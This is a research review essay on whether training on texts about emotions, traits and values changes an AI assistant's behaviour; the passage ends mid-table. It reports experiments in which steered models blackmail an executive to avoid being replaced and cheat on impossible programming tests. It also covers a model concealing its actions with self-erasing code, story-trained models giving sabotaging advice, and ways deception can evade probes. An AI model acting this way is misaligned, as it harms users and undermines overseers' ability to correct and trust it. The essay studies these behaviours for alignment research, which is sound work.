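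The directions came from stories about other people, but they also detected emotions in conversations with the Assistant that didn't name the emotion. In one prompt, a cheerful user has taken Tylenol, feels great and wants help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the score for "terrified" in later layers, although the user sounded just as happy. Sofroniew and colleagues also measured the scores at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. In eight conversations, those scores predicted the emotional content of the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

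To test steering, they first measured the model's preferences. They listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between each pair. From these choices they computed an Elo score for each activity, as is done to rank chess players. They then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Steering with the direction for "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 on average, and steering with the one for "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would then have a 77 percent or 15 percent chance, respectively. Across the 35 directions they tested, the more closely a direction's activation had tracked the model's preferences before steering, the more it shifted them when added ($r = 0.85$).

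This shows that the directions affect choices, but not necessarily through any state of the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues steered at the words describing the activity, so the model may have read "format data into tables" as something more blissful than it is and then chosen sensibly. Their misconduct experiments are more relevant to the value-word argument because in those they steered the model while it was acting.

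In one scenario, the Assistant works at a company under the name Alex. It learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The table gives the share of runs in which the Assistant blackmailed him. Each push was 5 percent of the typical activation size.

| Steering | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
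| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the Assistant cheated about 5 percent of the time when pushed strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when pushed equally strongly towards it. Pushing it towards "calm" rather than away from it lowered the rate from about 65 percent to about 10 percent.

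These are large effects from small changes, and the researchers found the directions in stories about other characters. Some of the results are less informative than others, though. Pushes towards "happy" and "sad" also reduced blackmail, so the drop to zero with "calm" may partly reflect something that many pushes have in common. Subtracting a fixed amount of "desperate" can move the activations past the absence of desperation to its opposite, so it doesn't cleanly test what happens when the representation is missing. The rise from 22 to 72 percent is harder to explain in these ways. For the blackmail tests, the researchers had to use an earlier version of the model, because the released one recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone.

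### Whose emotion the model represents

In a conversation, a model has to distinguish the user's emotion from the Assistant's. To find out how, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which each party had its own emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy Assistant. They extracted directions for each party's emotion twice, once from the tokens that party wrote and once from the tokens the other party wrote.

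The directions for the Assistant's emotion during its own turns closely matched those for the human's emotion during the human's turns. But the directions for the present speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's emotion. The model therefore represents "the one now speaking is desperate" and "the one I am answering is desperate" along different directions, although the emotions relate to one another in much the same way in both sets. Sofroniew and colleagues got very similar directions when they replaced the human and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no directions specific to the Assistant, though they can't rule them out.

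This finding is mostly encouraging for value documents. The original directions came from third-person stories, and they were more similar to the present-speaker directions than to the other-speaker directions. On a common set of texts, scores from the story directions and the present-speaker directions agreed fairly well (an average $r^2$ of 0.66). A third-person description of an honest Assistant could therefore activate the same pattern as when the Assistant speaks honestly. If values work like emotions here, the format of a document matters. A conversation in which a user tells the Assistant how honest it is might activate the representation of the other speaker's honesty, which overlaps little with the one the Assistant would need in its own turn.

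The emotion directions are local, which is less encouraging. They track the emotion that matters for the next few words and don't stay active to record how a particular character feels. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a more lasting record by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. It identified hidden emotions 76 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Instead of keeping a lasting record, the model may retrieve a character's emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant.

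An honest Assistant has to remain honest through hours of work in which honesty never comes up. If honesty is represented locally too, there may be no continuously active representation of the Assistant as honest for documents to strengthen. Training would then have to make the model recall honesty when a lie becomes convenient, such as when the last test fails.

### The Assistant as one character among many

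About five weeks before the emotion study, Marks and colleagues published a theory that predicts this kind of sharing. According to their persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. If the theory is right, the model has no separate machinery for the Assistant's honesty and uses what it learned from honest and dishonest people in text. The theory isn't independent of the emotion study, since Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah worked on both at Anthropic.

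Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work after the model has been trained as an assistant, which suggests that the features keep their meaning. Templeton and colleagues found features in an earlier Claude model that are active when people in pretraining text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Adding one of these features makes the Assistant behave the same way. In GPT-4o, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made the model broadly malicious, and the feature that best controlled the change was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found an axis in activation space with the Assistant at one end, near helpful human professionals. The same axis existed before the model was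 trained as an assistant.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it develops later, and researchers mostly report the features they can interpret. If so, the evidence overstates how much the model reuses. Some features do appear only after pretraining. They made up less than 1 percent of features in one study, but a small share can still matter. They often concern refusals, questions about the model's own emotions, and responses to false information, and the last is closely related to honesty.

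They are also unsure whether the Assistant's character explains everything the system does. The model could be anything from an agent with its own goals that merely plays the Assistant to a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals. One experiment counts against the purest version of the simulator view, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. A user's message describes a coin flip that will decide between a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and a plan to poison a city's water, which it dislikes, and breaks off just before the result. Claude continued the user's sentence with the result that led to the dice problem 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. Over many variants, the base model typically chose the two results about equally often.

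For value words, that leak is mild evidence of sharing in the opposite direction, from how the Assistant acts to how the model predicts other text. But Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could make models less like simulated characters. Their impression, which they did not measure, is that the theory hadn't become noticeably less useful during 2025, when such training grew a great deal.

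### States or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the emotion directions may represent situations rather than emotions. People use emotional words to describe situations, so a direction for "desperate" might track something like "an agent under pressure is running out of options". The model would then continue the situation as such situations usually continue in text, and the emotion would be a by-product. Peiris suggests that the model's own dimensions are features of the situation, such as how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences can be undone. Projecting these dimensions onto 171 emotion words would capture only part of them.

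Most of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's published report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one analysis, directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely and those for negative emotions made them less likely. In another, activity along the "desperate" direction rose before the model cheated on a task. Peiris finds these two results hard to reconcile if emotions drive conduct. The direction for "perfectionist", a trait rather than an emotion, restrained the model much as "paranoia" did. In a third case, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. Activity along "desperate" rose during its attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, while activity along "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

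None of this is decisive. Different emotions lead people to different kinds of misconduct, and someone who thinks she has finished a proof feels satisfied whether or not it is correct. Peiris also argues that if desperation had caused the cheating in the earlier study, the steered Assistant would have sounded desperate rather than composed, but people can hide desperation too. At one point Peiris claims that steering towards "desperate" changed the Assistant's tone but not its behaviour, when the study found that it changed the behaviour but not the tone.

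Peiris proposes measuring the emotion directions in episodes where Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, as it sometimes did, for example with code that erased itself. Anthropic's report describes those episodes with other tools but gives no emotion scores for them. If the emotion directions stay flat while features for concealment are strongly active, the directions miss something important about misconduct. That result wouldn't show that the directions track situations in the cases where they do respond.

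The same doubt applies to honesty. Stories about honest people are often set in courtrooms or confessionals, or just before a secret comes out. A direction extracted from these stories might represent "a situation in which people tell the truth". Steering along it could then produce honest answers by making the model treat a progress report like testimony under oath. Training on documents with the same settings might help when a user formally asks for the truth, but have no effect on routine messages where no one asks.

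A researcher can reduce this problem by keeping the situation fixed and varying only what the person does in it. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this for the Big Five personality traits in *From Representations to Behaviors*, using an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of sentences that began with the same situation and ended with opposite reactions. In one pair, a boss is counting on someone to finish a project by the end of the day, and the person either organises the work to meet the deadline or puts it off. The researchers then looked for features that were active much more often for one reaction than for the other, and tested whether adding each feature changed the model's answers to questions about how it would behave.

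Most of the features that distinguished the sentences did not work well for changing the model's answers. Three psychologists reviewed 723 candidates and judged only 138, or 19 percent, to be valid for steering. One feature was active on 88.4 percent of the conscientious reactions and 9.6 percent of the others, yet adding or subtracting it left the model's answer almost unchanged. That a feature detects a trait is therefore weak evidence that it can steer the model. But several features may carry the same information, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores conscientiousness when it answers.

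Zhang and colleagues then picked one feature for each trait and tested it on a separate set of realistic situations, in which the model advises a user and chooses among several courses of action. The table gives the share of choices that fit a high level of the trait.

| Trait | Pushed down | No steering | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
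| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

All five traits moved in the expected direction, and at least 94 percent of the answers remained coherent and followed the instructions. For neuroticism, the plain difference of averages raised the share to 92.9 percent but left only 14.1 percent of the answers usable. The selected features also kept their association with the trait when the researchers reworded the sentences. Since both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, these features can't just represent the situation, which weakens Peiris's reading as a general account of such directions.

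However, the study is about advice, and a model that recommends diligence to a user may still skip its own tests, so the study offers little evidence of self-attribution. The Big Five also group traits in ways that don't suit a developer. The scheme that Zhang and colleagues follow puts both straightforwardness and compliance under agreeableness, but an Assistant that has to tell a user her business plan is bad needs more straightforwardness and less compliance.

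### From emotions to honesty

Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that emotions are special, and they expect many of their findings to hold for other concepts. Their method would work just as well with stories about honest and dishonest characters. Still, there are two reasons to expect weaker results for values.

An emotion shows directly in the words of a text. To make the Assistant write as a desperate person would, later layers only need to make desperate words and plans more likely. Honesty, however, depends on how a statement relates to what the speaker believes. An Assistant that says "All the tests passed" is honest if it ran the tests and saw them pass, but dishonest if it didn't run them. Adding a fixed direction to the model's activations can therefore make the Assistant more honest only if later layers respond by comparing the answer with what the model has recorded about the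 tests. Otherwise it may just make the Assistant sound frank. Some steering does seem to do more than that, since an honesty direction made a Llama model contradict its own stated beliefs less often under pressure.

The other reason is that the concept behind a word may not produce the conduct a developer associates with it. "Loving" is perhaps the emotion word in the study closest to a value such as kindness. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards that emotion, the Assistant became more sycophantic. In one test, a user believed that his paintings foretold the future. The unsteered Assistant politely explained why coincidences are common, while the steered one called the paintings "a profound gift" and encouraged him to paint more. The representation strongly affected what the Assistant did, but a developer who wanted kindness would not have wanted that answer.

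Deception probes come closest to testing whether a model uses the same representation of honesty when it reads and when it acts. Marks and colleagues predict that when the Assistant deceives someone, the model represents this in much the same way as it represents deceptive people in its pretraining text. If the prediction is right, a probe fitted on text about liars should detect the Assistant's lies. They cite the prediction as a reason to expect that deception probes will stay useful, and Anthropic already monitors such probes when it audits new models.

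Related probes have had mixed results, and did worse than the emotion directions, which carried over from stories to the Assistant at the first attempt. Ying and colleagues' probes for true and false statements barely detected lies told to please the user unless the training data included such lies, and Natarajan and colleagues' probe for instructed deception flagged innocent requests for stories. The comparison with the emotion directions isn't quite fair, because the emotion study used stories about a character who has the trait in question, and neither of these probes was trained on such stories. A false statement about a city involves no liar, and an instruction to pretend doesn't really deceive anyone. A fairer test would fit the probe on matched stories in which one person admits a mistake and another conceals it, and then apply it to lies that the Assistant tells without being instructed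 to lie.

Even a probe that passed such a test could miss some deception. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob sincerely doesn't know, so a probe for lying characters wouldn't detect anything, but the user would still be misled about what the system knows. Documents about honesty could fail in the same way if they made both Alice and Bob honest but didn't stop the model from switching between them.

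### What training changes

None of the steering experiments involved training a model on text about an emotion or a trait. Sofroniew and colleagues come closest to testing training transfer when they compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. They used the same emotion directions to score both models just before the Assistant's reply. The trained model scored higher on "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and lower on "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The shift was much the same for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts ($r = 0.90$). When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model gave a flattered reply, while the trained model replied that the praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

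Sofroniew and colleagues assume that the directions mean the same thing before and after training, and they cite other evidence that representations stay stable. If so, training mostly changed when the Assistant activates representations it already had, which is the kind of change value documents are supposed to make. But this training was the whole process that turns a base model into Claude, not training on documents about emotions. The shift also barely depends on the prompt, so it looks more like a general change of mood than a link between a concept and the situations where it applies.

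Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect documents to work as well as demonstrations. Both demonstrations and statements about the Assistant are evidence of what it is like. One model, for example, learned from descriptions alone that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. If training only updated the model's beliefs about the Assistant's character, it wouldn't matter much which kind of evidence the developer supplied. But they consider that view of training somewhat too strong, and a document is also evidence about other things, such as how companies write about their products. A developer can make her documents more likely to work by making them resemble the Assistant's real work, with failed tests, impatient users and the Assistant's own words. As the documents become more like real conversations, the training inputs overlap more with those in the Assistant's turns, but the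 documents also become more like demonstrations, which don't need the value word.

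## Experiments that train on statements and test behaviour

If a model uses the same representation to read about a trait and to act on it, training on text about the trait should change what the Assistant does. Researchers have tested this since 2023, mostly with traits much simpler than honesty. In a typical experiment, they invent a chatbot and train a model on descriptions of how it behaves, without any examples. Then they ask the model to answer as that chatbot. Pretraining text can't mention an invented chatbot, so if the model behaves correctly, it must have learned this from the descriptions.

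### A chatbot called Pangolin

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA families on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, each with one task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Quokka answers every question with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". To test Pangolin, the researchers told the model, without mentioning German, that Pangolin had received a question such as "What's the weather like?" and let the model write Pangolin's reply.

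Training on 300 copies of a single description per chatbot failed. The largest GPT-3 model did the right task at most 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before training, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17 percent. The paraphrases probably worked because they have little in common except their meaning, whereas a model can simply memorise one repeated sentence.

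Berglund and colleagues also added descriptions of three other chatbots, with 50 demonstrations of each. The demonstrations showed that a description predicts behaviour, but didn't include any of the tested tasks. The table gives the results for the four GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Average of seven tasks | Quokka's sentence | Antonyms | Calling codes | German | Wrong answers |
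|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Babbage | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Curie | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Davinci | 37% | 100% | 70% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy rises with size, partly because small models are worse at these tasks even with the instruction in the prompt. Surprisingly, none of the four models answered in German, although Pangolin is the best-known example from this work. GPT-3 models did answer in German on most questions in a harder version of the experiment, with one wording of the prompt. In that version, the prompt called Pangolin only by another name, such as the assistant from the company Latent, and separate documents stated that Latent had released Pangolin. The best average over all seven tasks in that version was only 9 percent. So a model can combine two documents and act on the result, but whether it does depends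 heavily on the wording of the prompt.

Quokka and Albatross are the most relevant to honesty. Every model learned to call itself honest most of the time, and the largest always did. None learned to give wrong answers, the one task that depends on whether a statement is true. A developer who checked such a model by asking whether it was honest would learn only that it could repeat a sentence. Similarly, even the smallest model could learn to recall almost perfectly what each chatbot does, but small models improved much less at acting on the descriptions.

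Descriptions can also affect later training. Berglund and colleagues trained one copy of LLaMA-7B on all the descriptions and another on all except Pangolin's. They then used reinforcement learning to train both to write film reviews as Pangolin. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a review in German earned 10 more. After 500 steps, the copy that had read about Pangolin wrote 88 percent of its reviews in German. The other never discovered the reward for writing in German and levelled off at 0.94 points. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and the descriptions apparently made German likely enough to appear and be rewarded. Documents about values might likewise help a model learn honesty if later training rewards it, but documents that mention a way to cheat could help the model find it if training rewards cheating.

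### When statements and demonstrations disagree

The chatbots' descriptions did not conflict with any demonstrations, because no training example showed Pangolin answering in English. A developer's value documents may conflict with demonstrations in which the Assistant flatters users. Meinke and Evans (2023) created a similar conflict in *Tell, Don't Show*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on conversations in which the Assistant gave advice about broken objects, such as a chair, but refused to help with medical problems, such as an infected ear. They also included statements that the Assistant should answer questions about certain body parts that did not appear in the conversations.

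Meinke and Evans measured the effect of the statements by comparing the log-odds of an answer that begins "Sure" over one that begins "Sorry" in models trained with and without them. The statements shifted the log-odds by 0.58 in the stated direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.94. This multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 1 percent chance of giving advice becomes 1.8 percent, although Meinke and Evans give 3 percent. At either rate, the Assistant would still refuse almost every time.

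A second experiment compared models of different sizes. The demonstrations were short profiles of teachers, in which 80 percent of teachers in European countries were men and 80 percent in African countries were women, or the reverse. The statements described a country that had no profiles in the demonstrations, for example by claiming that nearly all of its teachers were women. The last column below expresses each effect as the chance that the model describes a teacher from that country as a woman, assuming the chance would be 20 percent with the demonstrations alone.

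| Model | Parameters | Shift in log-odds | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | about 330 million | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

A model that followed the statements completely would reach about 90 percent, which requires a shift of 3.6. Even the smallest model shifted in the right direction, but one about 500 times larger shifted only a little further. Both Llama models shifted more than Davinci despite being much smaller, so something other than size must matter a good deal.

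Meinke and Evans tested whether the models had only learned that "female" often appears near the name of a country. When they named the capital city in the prompt instead of the country, Davinci still shifted by 0.31. When the statements used "men" and "women", so that "male" and "female" never appeared with the country, it shifted by 0.35. They also had Llama 2 7B write the teacher's name first, so that it produced a man's or a woman's name before the word for gender, and it shifted by 0.87. The statements therefore seem to work partly through their meaning.

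The effect of a small shift depends on where the model starts. A shift of 0.58 raises a 1 percent chance to 1.8 percent, but a 50 percent chance to 64 percent. Statements about honesty could therefore change the Assistant's behaviour noticeably if the developer's conversations fit honesty and approval-seeking equally well, but they would do very little if the conversations have already taught it to flatter. This assumes that the shift is the same from any starting point, which the experiments didn't test. The models are also old. Evans, who worked on both studies, recommends the 2023 papers mainly for their experimental designs and concepts, because they concern weaker models.

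### One instruction or a hundred examples

Both of those experiments used behaviour the models already knew from pretraining, such as translating into German or naming an antonym. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can also learn a new procedure from a description. One data set contained randomly generated Python functions with invented names, such as Blaankle, which doubles a number and removes any minus sign, so it turns −3 into 6. As with a value document, a model can lower its loss on the function's code without getting better at using the function.

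Training on the code alone taught the models little or nothing about what the functions return unless they were prepared first. Cook and colleagues prepared them by training on 100 other functions, with both the code and 30 worked examples for each, and then trained them on the code of 100 new functions without examples. After both stages, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, computed the new functions correctly 37 percent of the time. One piece of code taught it about as much as up to 100 worked examples of the same function. The preparation apparently taught the model to turn code into behaviour, including code it saw later.

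The comparison with 100 examples should also count the 3,000 examples used for preparation. To teach a single function, a developer would do better to write 100 examples of it. If 100 examples would work equally well without preparation, descriptions require fewer examples overall only after about 30 new functions. A separate preparation stage isn't strictly necessary. When Cook and colleagues put everything into one mixture and repeated the new functions' code often enough, Llama 3.1 8B did almost as well as with two stages.

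Pretraining may already have done the preparation for honesty, because it contains many people who are described as honest and also act honestly. A sentence such as "The Assistant is honest" would then work as the code of a new function does after the preparation. Pretraining would contain much less text about a rule that a company has made up, such as when its Assistant may reveal confidential instructions, so the developer would probably need to add examples of that rule in use, or at least of similar rules.

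Other results from the same study are less favourable to value documents. Models learned the functions better from code than from English descriptions, which Cook and colleagues attribute partly to English being wordier and more ambiguous. The gap was smaller in larger models, but "honest" is far more ambiguous than "double the number". Models were also less reliable when trained on an instruction than when given it in the prompt, so a developer who wants honesty in one conversation may do better to ask for it there.

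The order of training also matters, because value documents often come before demonstrations. Cook and colleagues first trained models on the code of all the functions, then on examples for only some of them. The models learned to compute the other functions, and learned faster with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. But on ordinary programming problems, this order worked no better than training on the examples alone.

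Of Cook and colleagues' experiments, the one with ciphers is closest to the problem of underspecification. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Most examples on the web use a few popular shifts, such as 13, so they wrote demonstrations with a similar imbalance. GPT-4o trained on these examples did worse when the shift varied. It was much less sensitive to the shift when trained on the cipher's code instead, and it did best when trained on both the code and the unbalanced examples. The code covered shifts that were rare in the examples, and the examples gave the model practice in carrying out the procedure. Value documents might similarly cover situations that a developer's demonstrations miss.

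### From the behaviour back to the description

Descriptions could also help a model interpret demonstrations. A model that has read about an honest Assistant might recognise later examples as honesty, and so learn more from each one. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can recognise behaviour in this way, by inferring the best explanation for it from facts learned in training. They trained GPT-4o on questions and answers about three chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

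Imran and colleagues then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. It called itself Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when there were no earlier replies. But it failed to recognise itself as Albatross from wrong earlier answers, and vowel-heavy ones made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three chatbots, so only one of the six attempts succeeded.

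In another experiment, Imran and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. They had already trained one copy on descriptions of Axolotl. After four rounds, half the words in that copy's replies began with vowels, while the other copy took seven rounds to reach the same level. The reason for this difference is unclear. The first copy was most likely to call itself Axolotl after the second round, before it began using more words that started with vowels than the other copy did, and this tendency then mostly declined. It may have been forgetting the name, as Imran and colleagues suggest, or the descriptions may have helped without the model ever connecting the new replies to Axolotl.

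They propose two ways a model could get from the replies to the name. It might infer that the replies are in German and then recall which chatbot answers in German. Alternatively, training on the descriptions might have placed the name and the behaviour so close together in the model's representations that German replies activate the name directly. A model that reasons in steps should also be able to tell which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, which it couldn't do from closeness alone.

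Both Albatross experiments failed, although they used different models and tested opposite directions. A model can identify Pangolin from a single German sentence, but to recognise Albatross it has to compare the answers with what it knows. Honesty requires the same comparison. There are simpler explanations for the failures, however. Berglund and colleagues found wrong answers hard to grade automatically, and Imran and colleagues suggest that Albatross and Axolotl may be harder to name because their names have more tokens than Pangolin's.

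### Traits that the text never names

These experiments all trained on explicit descriptions, whereas *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained on stories about people and tested whether the Assistant picked up the characters' traits. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which a knowledgeable character helps somebody. In 100 of them, the other character insults the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. The researchers then tested the Assistant in conversations on topics that weren't in the stories, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping. It gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations when the user insulted it and in none when the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories only, it gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations when the user insulted it.

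Another experiment used stories that only hinted at a preference. For example, a helper might pause when someone mentions a spreadsheet, then give good advice about it. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any that stated the preference outright. The researchers then asked Kimi-K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, to choose between pairs of tasks.

| Training | Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Chooses logic puzzles over comforting books or films |
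|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Stories without a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Characters seem to like spreadsheets and dislike emotional support | 66% | 61% |
| Characters seem to dislike spreadsheets and like emotional support | 16% | 32% |

The characters never chose between tasks, so the model can't have copied a choice from the stories. It must have learned the preference from the characters' body language and applied it to the Assistant. The preference for spreadsheets also extended to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned.

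Characters influence the Assistant more when they resemble it. In another set of stories, when somebody told a character not to do something, helpful characters began to talk about bees and dismissive characters began to talk about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10 percent. When a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, made the Assistant dismissive, the pattern reversed. So the model had learned both quirks and tended to use the one that matched the character it was playing.

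Resemblance can involve features that a developer wouldn't think of. In some stories the helper had a mug or sweatshirt from a famous university such as Yale, and in others from a less selective one such as the University of Northern Iowa. The stories came from the same templates, with only the university's name filled in at the end. When somebody was confused, helpers from one group brought up otters and those from the other brought up octopuses. In test conversations, the Assistant showed the quirk of the famous-university helpers 49.6 percent of the time and that of the others 21.7 percent of the time. Characters' moral views also carried over. The Assistant gave answers that put future generations first 54.8 percent of the time when the characters from famous universities argued for that view, compared with 21.1 percent when they argued for helping people alive today.

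*Story Imprinting* explains these results by similarities between the model's internal states in stories and in conversations. If the two states are similar enough just after an insult, whatever the model learned to write next in the story also becomes more likely in the conversation. This resembles the overlap between activations in the calculation of a single training step. The explanation also fits the quirks better than the idea that training only gives the model evidence about who the Assistant is. The Assistant started to talk about bees, even though a story about a man who talks about bees is hardly evidence about an AI system.

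These experiments provide good evidence for training transfer and for self-attribution, since the model applied traits of human characters to the Assistant. But the preference for spreadsheets carried over even though the stories never stated it, so transfer doesn't require a value word. A developer could write stories that show people admitting their mistakes but never use the word "honest". If the results carry over to honesty, these characters should be helpful and polite, because a rude truth-teller would probably influence the Assistant less.

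Naming the trait in a story might still make the outcome easier to control. A story about a doctor who admits to a wrong diagnosis could illustrate honesty, humility or fear of a lawsuit, and the model has to infer which. Naming the trait could remove this ambiguity. *Story Imprinting* didn't compare stories that name a trait with otherwise identical stories that don't, so it can't show how much naming the trait would help.

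The format of the training data may also have made transfer easier. In most of the experiments, the training data consisted of a user asking for a story and the Assistant writing it, so the model was already producing the Assistant's turn. Selective transfer also occurred when the researchers trained a base model on the stories as plain documents, but it was substantially weaker when they mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining. Berglund and colleagues had found only a modest loss when web text made up 80 percent of their training data, so it is hard to predict how much dilution would weaken the effect of real value documents.

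### How honesty differs from answering in German

Almost any sentence a model writes shows whether it is answering in German, and nothing in Pangolin's situation strongly favours English. Honesty, by contrast, takes a different form in each situation. An Assistant has to recognise that "All the tests passed yesterday" would mislead the user, even if no training document mentions tests. It may also have to give up something else it has learned to pursue, such as pleasing the user or finishing the job.

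The sabotage experiment shows that transfer is possible despite both difficulties. Harmful advice looks different for a circuit breaker than for a tax return, yet the Assistant gave it on topics the stories had never covered, and despite its earlier training to be helpful and harmless. This result is worrying in itself, but it gives some hope that honesty could transfer too. However, the stories showed the behaviour in detail, so they were closer to demonstrations than to a statement that the Assistant takes revenge. When Meinke and Evans trained on bare statements that conflicted with demonstrations, the model mostly followed the demonstrations. None of these experiments kept rewarding the opposite behaviour after the model had learned the trait. Later training might do so, for example by rewarding the Assistant for claiming success.

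Honesty also has to be far more reliable than the behaviours in these experiments. A success rate of 37 percent on an invented function, or 16 percent for sabotage, is strong evidence that training on text changes behaviour, because the rate would otherwise be close to zero. For an Assistant's honesty, even 95 percent might be too low. If an Assistant has 20 separate opportunities to misreport its work during a long programming job, and is honest 95 percent of the time at each, it will finish the job without a false report only about 36 percent of the time.

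## Training on documents that name and explain values

The last of the five premises is that the change must be strong enough to govern the Assistant's behaviour in new situations and to survive further training. In 2026 several groups tested this by training models on the kind of document a developer would write, setting out an Assistant's values and the arguments for them. They then gave the models opportunities to blackmail, sabotage or deceive. In some experiments the misconduct almost disappeared, and in others the documents had no consistent effect. Much of the difference seems to come from what the models learned after the documents.

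### One set of demonstrations, two values

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic documents about its specification before training it on any demonstrations. Their simplest experiment uses conversations in which the Assistant states its tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. An Assistant might say this because it values affordable things, favours American things, or just likes cream cheese. Li and colleagues wrote two specifications with the same tastes, explaining them by affordability in one and by American culture in the other. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

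The copies then differed on subjects that the conversations never mentioned. The copy trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the copy trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly. These results are averages over four training runs.

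This is the expected effect of value words on underspecified data. The documents determine in advance which value a model learns from the cheese conversations. But documents that praise American culture might simply make a model more pro-American whatever it learns next, and the cheese conversations might contribute nothing.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated these possibilities by repeating the experiment on six models. Let $T$ be how strongly a model expresses the value. They calculated

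$$I = (T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}}) - (T_{\text{documents only}} - T_{\text{neither}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents on a model that is also trained on the cheese conversations, and the second is their effect on a model that isn't. Suppose a model picks the affordable item 40 percent of the time with neither kind of training, 50 percent with the cheese conversations, 55 percent with the documents and 80 percent with both. The documents add 30 percentage points with the cheese conversations and 15 without them, so $I$ is 0.15. If the documents only pushed the model towards the value in general, $I$ would be about zero.

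| Model | $I$ for affordability | $I$ for America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **+0.160** |
| Gemma | **+0.115** | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **+0.092** |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | **+0.199** | +0.010 |
| Granite | **+0.084** | **+0.062** |

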